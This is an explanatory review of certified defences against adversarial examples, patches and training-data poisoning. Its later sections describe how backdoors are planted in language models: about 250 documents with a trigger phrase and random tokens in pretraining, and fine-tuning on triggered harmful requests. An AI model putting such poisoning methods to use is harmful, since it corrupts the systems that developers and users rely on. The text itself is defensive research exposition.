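# Does certified robustness extend beyond Lp perturbations to patches, poisoning and semantic changes?

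## What a robustness certificate promises and why its reach is disputed

A robustness certificate is a proof, for one input to a machine-learning model, that no attack within a stated limit changes the model's output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that sort photographs into classes such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that pixel changes too small for a person to notice could make a leading classifier change its answer. Researchers call an input designed to cause a mistake an adversarial example. Many defences against such inputs failed. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted 18 published defences that later studies had shown to be weaker than first reported. Certificates are an attempt to avoid such failures, because a proof covers every attack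 within its limit, including those not yet invented.

The limit comes from a threat model, which states what an attacker may change and by how much. In the usual threat model for images, the attacker may alter every pixel a little, and the change is measured by an Lp norm. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. All inputs within a fixed distance of the original form an Lp ball, and a certificate for that ball establishes that the model gives the same answer everywhere inside it, but doesn't cover inputs outside it.

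Three figures describe how well a defence works. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a certificate for the stated attack size. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the specific attacks tried. For a given threat model, accuracy against a perfect attacker lies between the last two figures. The gap between them can shrink if a tighter proof raises certified accuracy or a stronger attack lowers empirical robust accuracy.

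### Randomized smoothing

Most certificates for large models come from randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form. The method can use any ordinary classifier as its base model, and runs it on copies of the image with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every value. If the base model returns the top class with probability at least pA and any other class with probability at most pB, the smoothed answer cannot change within an L2 radius of R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. The guarantee holds because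 moving the image a short way shifts the distribution of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new distributions largely overlap, so the class probabilities cannot change much, whatever the base model. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from the two probabilities alone. Nobody can compute those probabilities exactly for a neural network, so they estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies per image, which left a chance of at most 0.1% that a given certificate was wrong.

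### What an L2 radius leaves out

The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on which Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised the figure at 0.5 to 71% by placing a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of a standard classifier. Gains at larger radii have come more slowly. The best model in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reaches 51.2% at radius 1.0 and 25.0% at 2.5. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), which chooses the noise level separately for each image, reports 48.0% at 1.0.

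Those radii are small compared with the changes that other attacks make. A 224×224 colour image holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1 here. An adversarial patch is a bounded region of the image, such as a sticker, whose pixels the attacker may set to anything. A 32×32 patch covers 2% of the image and contains 3,072 values. If every value moves from one end of the scale to the other, the L2 distance is √3,072, or about 55, so the patch can move the image up to 22 times as far as a radius of 2.5. A uniform brightness shift of 0.4 changes every value in the image and moves it 0.4 × √150,528, or about 155, which is 62 times that radius.

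A radius of 2.5 covers an attack that flips two pixels completely, since two pixels hold six values and √6 is about 2.45. It also covers an even brightness shift across the whole image of up to 2.5/388, or about 0.006, which is less than two of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image file records brightness.

Certifying a larger ball does not solve the problem. Even when all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the largest radius that smoothing can certify is about four times σ, the standard deviation of the noise. A radius of 55 would need a σ near 14, on values that run from 0 to 1, and no picture is recognisable under that much noise. The brightness shift has a more basic problem, because for most photographs an L2 ball of radius 155 also contains a plain grey square. A model that gave one answer throughout each such ball would have to give the grey square the labels of all those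 photographs at once. But the brightness shift itself varies only one number, so it traces a line through the space of images, and a certificate for that line need not cover the ball around it.

### The case for rebuilding the proofs

Supporters of the extensions start from what attackers can access. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) objects that making small changes to every pixel requires direct access to the network's input. Putting a sticker on a stop sign does not. The sticker is plainly visible and people still read the sign correctly, but the classifier fails. The paper regards such physical attacks as the more concerning threat, and patches as a way to quantify it.

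They could also point out that the leading practical defence against 42×42 patches on ImageNet, which had no proof, had just fallen to 14% accuracy under a new attack. A certified defence cannot fail in that way as long as the attacker stays within the threat model. A patch can be a very large change in L2 distance, but it covers only one area of the image. A defence that classifies from separate pieces of the image can therefore count how many pieces one patch could touch, and Levine and Feizi based their proof on that count.

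*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Mittal and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar design by examining why patches work. In a conventional network, each internal feature draws on a large area of the image, so one small patch corrupts many features. *PatchGuard* restricted each feature to a small area and masked the suspicious ones. TSS, short for transformation-specific smoothing, extended certified robustness to changes such as rotation and brightness. These researchers share the view that the Lp ball was a convenient first threat model and that the proof technique still works with a better threat model.

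### The case against

The older complaint is about which attacks the defences assume. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed more than fifty defence papers and found that nearly all assumed an attacker who receives a randomly drawn image and may alter it only within a small Lp distance. They called these setups "toy games" with no tie to a specific security concern, and argued that real attackers work under other constraints. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film it off a television, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer composes an image from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make changes nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. Lp norms also don't track what people notice. Shifting an image sideways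 by one pixel is a subtle change to the eye but, for most images, a large one in any Lp norm.

Their examples support the case for semantic certificates more than the case for patch certificates. The pirate's cropping is a geometric change, which a semantic certificate is supposed to handle. But someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it, which takes less skill than computing a sticker and works against every model. A patch certificate gives no protection against either attack. To show that such a certificate matters in practice, its advocates need settings in which a patch is the attacker's best option.

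Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, accept the mathematics of certification but argue that it does not yet amount to security. Their first argument, which they call detection without distinction, concerns inputs that an attacker has already altered. A system in use receives only the image that arrives, not the original. If the attacker has moved that image far enough into the region of a wrong class, the model returns the wrong class with a valid certificate, because every nearby image gets the same wrong answer.

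*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives a partial answer to this objection. If the attacker moved the clean image by no more than r, the clean image lies within r of the received one. A certificate of radius r around the received image therefore covers the clean image too, and both must get the same label. The equivalent for patches took longer, but *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) can certify images that already carry a patch, which earlier defences based on masking could not. The objection still applies to attackers who exceed the limit, as a sizeable sticker does when the L2 radius is between 0.5 and 3.

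The second argument is that protection shrinks when the attacker switches norms. An L2 certificate of radius r covers a uniform shift of only r/√d per value, where d is the number of values in the input. For the ImageNet picture above, that is r/388. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) acknowledges that high certified accuracy in an L-infinity ball does not generally carry over to other kinds of change. Rebuilding the proof for another threat leaves a similar gap, since a certificate against patches does not cover a change of lighting, and an attacker can use either.

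Cullen and colleagues also object that practitioners have no clear criteria for comparing certification schemes, and that users who hear the word "guaranteed" may expect far more than a proof about a small ball around an input. Software can make even that limited guarantee false. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* shows a case where ordinary computer rounding produced a certificate of radius 1.26 around a point with an adversarial example at distance 0.8. The paper also provides a fix that barely slows the computation, but a user would have had no reason to suspect the error. Cullen and colleagues place the available code at "low levels of technology readiness", far from something an engineer could install.

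*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* considers the objection that partial protection still helps, since a model with a small certified radius is harder to attack than one with none. It responds that the benefit depends on people knowing how partial the protection is, and that researchers present certificates in a way that does not match what certificates can do. Someone who mistakes a limited proof for general security may leave other risks unattended. This is a strong reason to publish the limit alongside the word "certified", but a weaker reason to doubt the proofs themselves. The "(Yet)" in the title also suggests that certification could improve.

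### Use outside the laboratory

A web search found no deployed product documented as using a certified defence. This is weak evidence that none exists, since companies need not publish how they protect their models, but it is unsurprising given how long certification takes. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture in 2019, and the best model of Lei and colleagues took 101 seconds in 2025 on a newer processor. Prediction without a certificate is much faster, and Cohen and colleagues classified an image in 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies. An operator could therefore measure certified accuracy in advance and run only the predictions in service, but the individual decisions would then carry no proof. Verifiers that analyse the network directly, without random noise, are also slow, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* rules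 them out for checking each input in real time.

Companies have researched certified defences. Microsoft's *Denoised smoothing* describes how to wrap an existing classifier in one without retraining it. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) tested the feasibility of running a faster approximation of smoothing on a Raspberry Pi 4 and a similar small board. In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues still described smoothing as "often too expensive for deployment". Their substitute cuts certification from 1,950 runs of the model to one, but it no longer provides a proof for each input. Instead, it keeps the share of inputs that are wrongly approved below a chosen level on average, which was 5% in their ImageNet test.

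### Where the two views collide

Engineering may improve speed, but whether the extensions fit real attackers is a separate question, and the answer depends on a different fact for each threat. Patch proofs assume a maximum size and a simple placement. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) objects that these assumptions do not always hold in practice, for instance in medical images, where artefacts can be irregular or scattered. In data poisoning, an attacker adds, removes or alters training examples to change what the trained model does. A certificate against poisoning covers a certain number of poisoned examples, and the two sides disagree about whether that number is close to what an attacker could plant. Semantic transformations, such as rotation, scaling or a change of lighting, leave the meaning of an input intact. Certifying robustness to them is difficult from the start because someone must first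 define mathematically which changes count.

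## Whether patch certificates are large enough for physical attacks

A patch certificate depends on how much of the model's evidence the patch can affect. Some defences limit this influence, while others mask parts of the image in turn so that at least one mask covers the whole patch.

### Counting votes

Levine and Feizi classify an image using overlapping vertical strips. The base model receives one strip at a time, s pixels wide and the full height of the image, with everything else blanked out, and votes for a class. A strip starts at every column of pixels, wrapping around at the image's edge if needed, so an image 32 pixels wide has 32 strips. The final prediction is the class with the most votes, and a tie goes to whichever class comes first in a fixed list.

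If the strips are 4 pixels wide and a patch covers columns 10 to 14, the patch touches the eight strips that start at columns 7 to 14. In general, a patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 strips of width s. The other strips contain none of the patch, so the base model's votes on them cannot change. At worst, every touched strip switches its vote from the winner to the strongest rival, and each switch reduces the lead by two. The prediction is therefore safe if the lead is at least 2(m + s − 1), or one vote more if a tie would go to the rival.

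Suppose an image has 32 strips, each 4 pixels wide (s = 4), and the patch is 5 pixels wide (m = 5). The patch touches 8 strips, so the winning class needs a lead of 16 votes, or 17 if it would lose a tie. If the vote is 25 to 7, the lead is 18. The worst possible patch would change the vote to 17 to 15, so the prediction would stay the same. A patch 8 pixels wide touches 11 strips, which raises the required lead to 22 or 23. The same image has no certificate against this wider patch, which could change the vote to 14 to 18.

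This argument does not depend on how the base model works. It also does not depend on the height of the patch, so the certificate covers even a stripe running from the top of the image to the bottom. Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence against poisoned data, applies the same count to models trained on separate parts of a training set.

The proof is exact because the defence can check every strip, which takes 32 runs of the model for an image with 32 strips. An earlier method by Levine and Feizi, designed for attacks on scattered pixels, showed the base model a random selection of pixels. For small images of handwritten digits, it kept 45 of 784 pixels, which allows about 4 × 10⁷³ selections. That is too many to run, so the method estimates the vote from a sample, and its certificate holds only with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, replacing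 random sampling with a full count raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4%.

Using connected strips also helps because a patch is connected. In Levine and Feizi's example of a 3×3 patch on an 8×8 image, four pixels chosen at random have a 46% chance of including part of the patch, compared with 25% for a 2×2 block.

In 2020 Levine and Feizi's method reached 57.6% certified and 83.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 5×5 patches. The only earlier certified defence, which tracked the possible range of every value through the network, reached 30.3% and 47.8%. On ImageNet, against 42×42 patches, their method reached 13.9% certified and 44.6% clean accuracy. It used strips 25 pixels wide there, so a patch touched 66 of them and the winning class needed a lead of 132 votes for certification. The classifier was also wrong on more than half of ordinary pictures, which few operators would accept.

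### Masking the patch

*PatchGuard* replaced the vote with a mask over suspicious features. In ResNet-50, a standard network, each internal feature draws on 483×483 pixels, which is more than the whole image. A patch covering 3% of the pixels made 99.9% of its ImageNet predictions wrong. *PatchGuard* reduced the area each feature draws on to 17×17 pixels, so a patch could corrupt only a small window of features.

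For each class, the defence deletes the window with the most evidence for that class. If an attacker puts very strong evidence for a wrong class into the patch, the window covering the patch becomes the strongest and the defence deletes it. If the attacker uses weaker evidence so that a clean window is stronger, the defence deletes at least as much evidence as the patch contributed. Either way, the wrong class ends up with no more evidence than it had outside the patch. The correct class can lose all its evidence inside the patch and then its strongest remaining window. If the correct class still wins for every possible patch position, the image is certified.

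*PatchGuard* reached 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, where it applied the masking to strips like those of Levine and Feizi, it reached 84.6% clean and 57.7% certified accuracy against patches covering 2.4%. Clean accuracy on ImageNet remained low because features computed from small areas don't capture an object's overall shape.

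*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) removed that restriction by masking the image itself, which works with any classifier. The defence uses a set of masks large enough, and close enough together, that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. It applies each mask in turn and compares the predictions. If they all agree, it returns that label. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in the set, one at a time, as a second mask. If none of the second masks changes the label, the defence returns it. If no label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

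An image earns a certificate if the base model labels its clean version correctly under every pair of masks. The proof goes through the three ways in which the defence can return a label:

- If all the first masks agree, the label is right, because one of them covers the patch and gives the correct answer.
- If a label survives every second mask, it is also right, because one of the second masks covers the patch.
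- The majority label cannot be wrong. If it were, the mask that covers the patch would have disagreed with it, and the correct label would have survived every second mask, so the defence would already have returned it.

The condition is demanding because the base model must recognise the picture with any two masks blacked out. With the standard 36 masks, a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image requires masks of 64×64 pixels, so two of them can hide 16% of the picture. Modern classifiers can often still recognise it. *PatchCleanser* reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, less than a point below the undefended model, and 62.1% certified accuracy for patches covering 2% of the pixels. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to pictures with several labels, still described *PatchCleanser* as the best defence for single-label pictures.

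Its weakness is speed, since each prediction takes many runs of the model. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, combined the two approaches. The early layers of their network see only small areas and run once. The defence then masks the resulting features instead of the image, so only the later layers have to run repeatedly. Moving the dividing point trades accuracy for speed, as their comparison for a 2% patch on ImageNet shows:

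| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| Derandomized smoothing (strips) | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE, slowest version | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCURE, fastest version | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |

PatchCleanser scores slightly lower here than in its own paper because the original model was trained on additional images. The fastest version of PatchCURE runs almost as fast as an undefended model, so slowness is no longer a strong objection to certified defences against patches. The remaining drawback is the limited guarantee, which covers 44% of images at full speed and 62% at about a hundredth of that speed.

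### Images that arrive with a patch already on them

These figures are for clean test images with known labels. Xiang and colleagues present certified accuracy as an estimate of how the defence will perform in use, and do not aim to guarantee its predictions on individual images there. Cullen and colleagues' objection about inputs an attacker has already altered therefore applies to PatchCleanser and PatchCURE.

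Zhou and colleagues proved in October 2026 that this limitation is inherent in earlier masking defences. Without a known correct label, a defence has to check whether every masked version of the image gets the same prediction as the unmasked image. If a patch has fooled the model, the mask that covers the patch restores the correct label, so the predictions disagree and the defence cannot certify its answer, even if that answer is correct.

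Their own defence, MRCert, first checks whether the prediction stays the same under every pair of masks. If it does, MRCert treats the image as clean, and certifies it if the prediction also stays the same under every set of three masks. Otherwise, it looks for a single mask after which no two further masks change the prediction. That mask has presumably removed the patch, so MRCert returns the label predicted with it applied. It certifies that label only if no three further masks change it either. The extra masks are necessary because a certificate for a patched image must cover every image that differs from it by one patch, including images with two patches and the clean original.

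The proof assumes that every input is either clean or a clean image with one patch of at most the stated size. It also guarantees only that the model gives the patched image the same label as the clean original, and that label may be wrong.

Zhou and colleagues compared the defences on ImageNet with 32-pixel patches, which cover about 2% of the image. PatchCURE had 81.4% clean accuracy and 53.4% certified accuracy. The certified figure is below its published maximum of 61.6% but close to that of one of its intermediate versions. MRCert had similar clean accuracy, at 81.3%, but its certified accuracy was only 39.5%. Only 15.6% of images met MRCert's stricter condition that every version of the image with a single patch must also be certifiable, which requires a correct label under every set of four masks. A smoothing baseline of the same kind as Levine and Feizi's strip method scored 71.4%,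 41.2% and 12.1% on the same three measures.

They also attacked 500 images with real 32-pixel patches, which reduced the undefended model to 0% accuracy. PatchCURE recovered the correct label for 62.2% of the patched images but certified none of them. MRCert recovered 49.0% and certified 24.8%. PatchCURE is the better choice for an operator who wants the most correct answers. MRCert is better where the system can treat certified answers differently, for example by acting on them automatically and sending the rest to a person. Certifying the 50,000-image ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

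### From labels to robot actions

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) extended masking to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a short sequence of movements. Unlike labels, two sequences of movements almost never match exactly, so the defence needs a tolerance. CertVLA sets it by measuring how much each pair of masks changes the robot's actions in runs without an attack.

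Each time the robot needs new actions, CertVLA searches for a mask under which the model's actions change by no more than the tolerance when any second mask is added. One of the second masks must cover the patch, so the actions the robot carries out are provably close to those the model would have chosen with the patch erased, whatever the patch looks like. If every decision in a run passes, the certificate covers the whole run, even if the patch moves within the camera image between decisions.

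This proves task success only under a further condition, which Lu and colleagues call dual-mask rollout correctness: any run whose actions all stay this close to patch-free ones must succeed. Their theorem assumes this condition without proving it. A small error can make a robot drop a cup, so whether the condition holds depends on how much error the task allows. The tolerance was also so strict that the calibration allowed CertVLA to refuse certificates to up to half of all attack-free runs.

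In simulation, between 62% and 94% of runs under patch attack succeeded with a certificate, depending on the model. With adversarial textures on objects, the range was 56% to 89%. These rates are not comparable with certified accuracy on images, because Lu and colleagues counted certificates only in runs under the attacks they tried. A different patch could cause more decisions to fail the test, leaving the robot with a warning but no guarantee.

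The evidence from a physical robot is thin. In ten trials of a pick-and-place task, a patch cut the success rate from 90% to 40%. CertVLA raised it to 60%, a difference of two trials that could easily be chance. With CertVLA, 30% of the trials both succeeded and had a certificate. The attack had a larger effect, and together with other recent work that Lu and colleagues describe, it shows that patches are a practical way to attack robots. A 2025 study by Taowen Wang and colleagues demonstrated physical patches against robot models, and a 2026 paper on *UPA-RFAS* produced patches that transfer across models, tasks and viewpoints, and from simulation to real robots.

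### How the assumptions compare with real stickers

A 32-pixel patch is one seventh as wide as a 224-pixel image, so on a 76 cm stop sign that fills the image, it corresponds to a sticker about 11 cm square. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a 64×64 patch, which would be 22 cm wide on the sign, and to 20.5% for a 112×112 patch, which would be half as wide as the sign. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as a single sticker grows, but it still covers some images when the sticker is large enough for any passer-by to notice.

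The number of stickers matters more. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues fooled a traffic-sign classifier by putting several small stickers on a stop sign. A certificate for one patch covers such an attack only if all the stickers fit inside a single square of the certified size. Stickers spread across the sign don't fit inside an 11 cm square. Xiang and colleagues tested two separate patches, each covering 1% of the image, on 500 ImageNet pictures. Certified accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for a single patch covering 2%.

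Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor the smoothing baseline certifies a single image against two patches of 48×48 pixels or more. Two 48×48 patches cover 9% of the image, only slightly more than the single 64×64 patch against which PatchCleanser certifies 46.1% of images. Masking has to allow for both patches in both rounds, so the base model must recognise the image under four masks. With the standard 36 positions, each mask would be 77 pixels wide, and four of them can hide almost half of the image.

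Zhou and colleagues describe physical attacks as a threat to commercial autonomous vehicles, citing a 2025 study of commercial traffic-sign recognition by Ningfei Wang and colleagues. A certificate covers a sticker on the road only if the sticker appears small enough in the camera image. The sticker's width in the image doubles each time the car halves its distance from it, unless the system first crops and rescales the sign. A patch also grows in the image as a robot's wrist camera approaches an object, so it may be within the certified size at the start of a movement and exceed it by the end.

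Shape is easier to deal with. Most published results assume a square patch, but Xiang and colleagues showed that six mask shapes are enough to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, from a line one pixel thick to a 22×22 square. This wider coverage lowered certified accuracy on their 500 images from 68.2% to 49.8%. An irregular sticker is also covered if it fits inside one of the certified rectangles. The scattered artefacts that *Filtered-ViT* describes in medical images usually would not fit, and they pose the same difficulty as multiple stickers.

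All the masking defences also need an estimate of the patch size before the attack. Overestimating it does fairly little harm. When Xiang and colleagues assumed four times the true area, clean accuracy barely changed and certified accuracy declined gradually. Underestimating it removes the guarantee, and the attacker can choose the sticker's size after the defender has fixed the masks.

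## Whether poisoning certificates cover as many bad examples as attackers need

Most poisoning certificates limit how many training examples the attacker may change, but not how much each one changes.

### Voting across shards

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave the first certificates against arbitrary insertions and deletions of training examples. Their method, DPA for short, has three steps:

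1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning data into a number, assigns each training example to one of k shards. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by k.
2. Each shard trains one base model, which sees no other data.
3. The base models vote on each new input, and a fixed order of classes settles ties.

The hash depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example never moves another to a different shard. Each insertion or deletion therefore affects one base model and at most one vote. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each shard and fix the random seed. As with the image strips, each changed vote reduces the lead by at most two, so the number of insertions and deletions the certificate covers is half the lead, rounded down.

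Suppose 50 base models vote 34 to 12, with the other four votes scattered. If 11 votes switched from the leading class to the runner-up, the two would tie at 23. The certificate therefore covers 11 insertions or deletions if ties go to the leading class, and 10 if they go to the runner-up. Replacing an example counts as both a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different shard, so the certificate covers five replacements under either tie rule.

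The proof covers removing training examples as well as adding them, so the operator does not need a clean training set. If the 50 models have already trained on 10 planted examples and vote 34 to 12, the certificate proves that models trained without those examples would have given the same answer. This avoids much of Cullen and colleagues' objection about inputs that an attacker has already altered, as long as the number of planted examples is within the limit.

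The same reasoning applies to backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small black square or an unusual phrase. A certificate for an input containing the trigger proves that a limited number of poisoned examples did not cause the answer. It does not prove that the trigger is harmless, since a large enough square could hide the object and fool even a model trained on clean data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) therefore states that the protection assumes the trigger does not fool such a model.

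### How large the certificates are

Even a unanimous vote of k models certifies at most k/2 changes, so large certificates need many shards. But more shards leave each model with less data. Levine and Feizi's results show the effect on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and the photographs of CIFAR-10:

| Dataset | Training images | Shards | Clean accuracy | Changes certified for half of test images |
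|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Digits are so easy to recognise that a model trained on about 50 of them is right 77% of the time, and 1,200 such models make a good ensemble. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on 1,000 photographs is right only 56% of the time. Nine changes amount to 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

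Certificates cover many more bad examples if the attacker can change only labels. The images are then trustworthy, so every base model can learn visual features from all of them while using only the labels in its own shard. With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, this variant certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels, at 89.0% clean accuracy. It suits an operator who collects the images and pays strangers to label them, but it gives no guarantee against an attacker who can also add images.

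Wang and Feizi tried DPA on a harder task, the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet shrunk to 64×64 pixels. A single model reached 52.5% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 35.9% with three shards and 18.3% with 16. Even 16 models can never certify more than eight changes. Computing time was less of a problem because they made each network narrower. All 16 models trained in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large one.

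They also tested a backdoor attack that put a 16×16 black square on training images and changed their labels. With 32 poisoned images, the attack worked on 70% of test images against the single model. It worked on only 23% against the 16-shard ensemble, even though altering 32 images counts as 64 changes, eight times the largest possible certificate. With 128 poisoned images, the success rates rose to 95% against the single model and 84% against the ensemble. Voting therefore helped beyond the certified range, but poisoning four times as many images removed most of the benefit.

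### How much better a defence could be

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, obtained larger certificates by letting the training subsets overlap. Their method splits the data into k × d pieces and gives each piece to d of the k × d base models, so each model still sees about 1/k of the data. A poisoned example can now affect d models, but each has a proportionally smaller vote. The certificate can also account for how those d models vote, since an attacker gains nothing by corrupting models that already favour the rival class.

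On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, this raised certified accuracy against 10 changes from 46.4% to 50.3%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged. The largest gains were 3.05 percentage points on MNIST and 4.77 on the traffic signs. The method requires d times as many models, which for CIFAR-10 means 1,600 instead of 50.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), a second paper by the same three researchers, suggests why the gains are small. Suppose the most data-efficient learning method needs at least n clean examples to classify an input accurately. The paper conjectures that no defence with N training examples can then tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that once more than one example in n is poisoned, a sample large enough to learn from will usually include a poisoned one.

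They proved the conjecture for several simplified tasks, including one in which each class forms a Gaussian cloud of points, but not in general. If it is true, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. When the most efficient learner needs n examples to predict accurately, DPA can split N training examples into N/n shards and train one voter on each. A clear majority of the voters then certifies a number of changes proportional to N/n.

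The remaining way to improve is to learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues trained the base models on varied copies of each image, which roughly doubled the number of changes DPA could certify on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs, at similar accuracy. Pretraining can also reduce n, and the language-model certificates below depend on it.

### How few documents an attacker needs

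Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks on language models by the share of training data the attacker controls. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether that share determines an attack's success. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

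The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, where a developer adapts a trained model with a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack succeeded even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

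These experiments do not show a complete attack on a commercial model. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a subtler one may take more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that follows. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Still, 250 documents is a small number for anyone who can publish on the web. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

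### Whether a count of 250 is within reach

Attackers seem to need a fixed number of bad examples rather than a fixed share of the data, which supports certifying a number, as DPA does. Collecting more data probably won't make attacks much harder by itself, but it should help a defender who uses voting. If the shards stay the same size, doubling the data doubles both the number of shards and the largest possible certificate, while the number of bad examples an attacker needs hardly changes.

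The arithmetic is much less favourable for language models. Certifying 250 insertions takes a lead of 500 votes, so the defender needs at least 500 separately trained models, even if they all agree. If the winner typically had 70% of the votes and its rival 20%, the defender would need 1,000. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, using a rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Splitting that data into 500 shards leaves 520 million tokens in each, enough by the same rule for a model of 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the original. An ensemble of such models could not replace it, and nobody has certified a large language model against poisoned pretraining data in this way.

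The certificate is also pessimistic, because it is calculated as if one bad example were enough to take over a base model. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, even 100 were not enough to do this. If that held for each model in an ensemble of 20, an attacker would need more than 1,100 documents to control a majority of 11. This is a reason to expect voting to help in practice, but not a proof, and small models trained on small shards may be easier to corrupt.

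### Ruling out one harmful output

Much of the difficulty comes from requiring that the output not change at all, as DPA's certificate does, even though many changes to a language model's wording are harmless. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) separates two guarantees. Stability means that poisoning cannot change the output, while validity means that it cannot produce a particular harmful output, whatever else it changes. Targeted Partition Aggregation, the paper's method for certifying validity, uses the same shards and votes as DPA but calculates the least poisoning needed to make the harmful token win.

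Suppose 100 base models vote on the next token. The leading token gets 50 votes, the runner-up 30, the harmful token 5, and other tokens share the remaining 15. Changing 10 votes could tie the leader and the runner-up at 40, so stability holds only up to 9 poisoned examples unless the leader wins ties. The harmful token has to overtake both of them. With 23 changed votes it could reach 28, but the top two would have at least 57 in total, so one of them would have at least 29. With 24 changes, the attacker can take 22 votes from the leader and 2 from the runner-up, leaving each with 28 and the harmful token with 29. Validity therefore holds up to 23 poisoned examples, more than twice the limit for stability.

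Each token in a longer output depends on those before it, so the base models vote on one token at a time, adding each winner to the text before the next vote. To certify a stretch of text as stable, Ghitu and Wicker take the smallest certificate of any token in it. For a harmful phrase, they give the models the beginning of the phrase and test whether poisoning could make them continue it.

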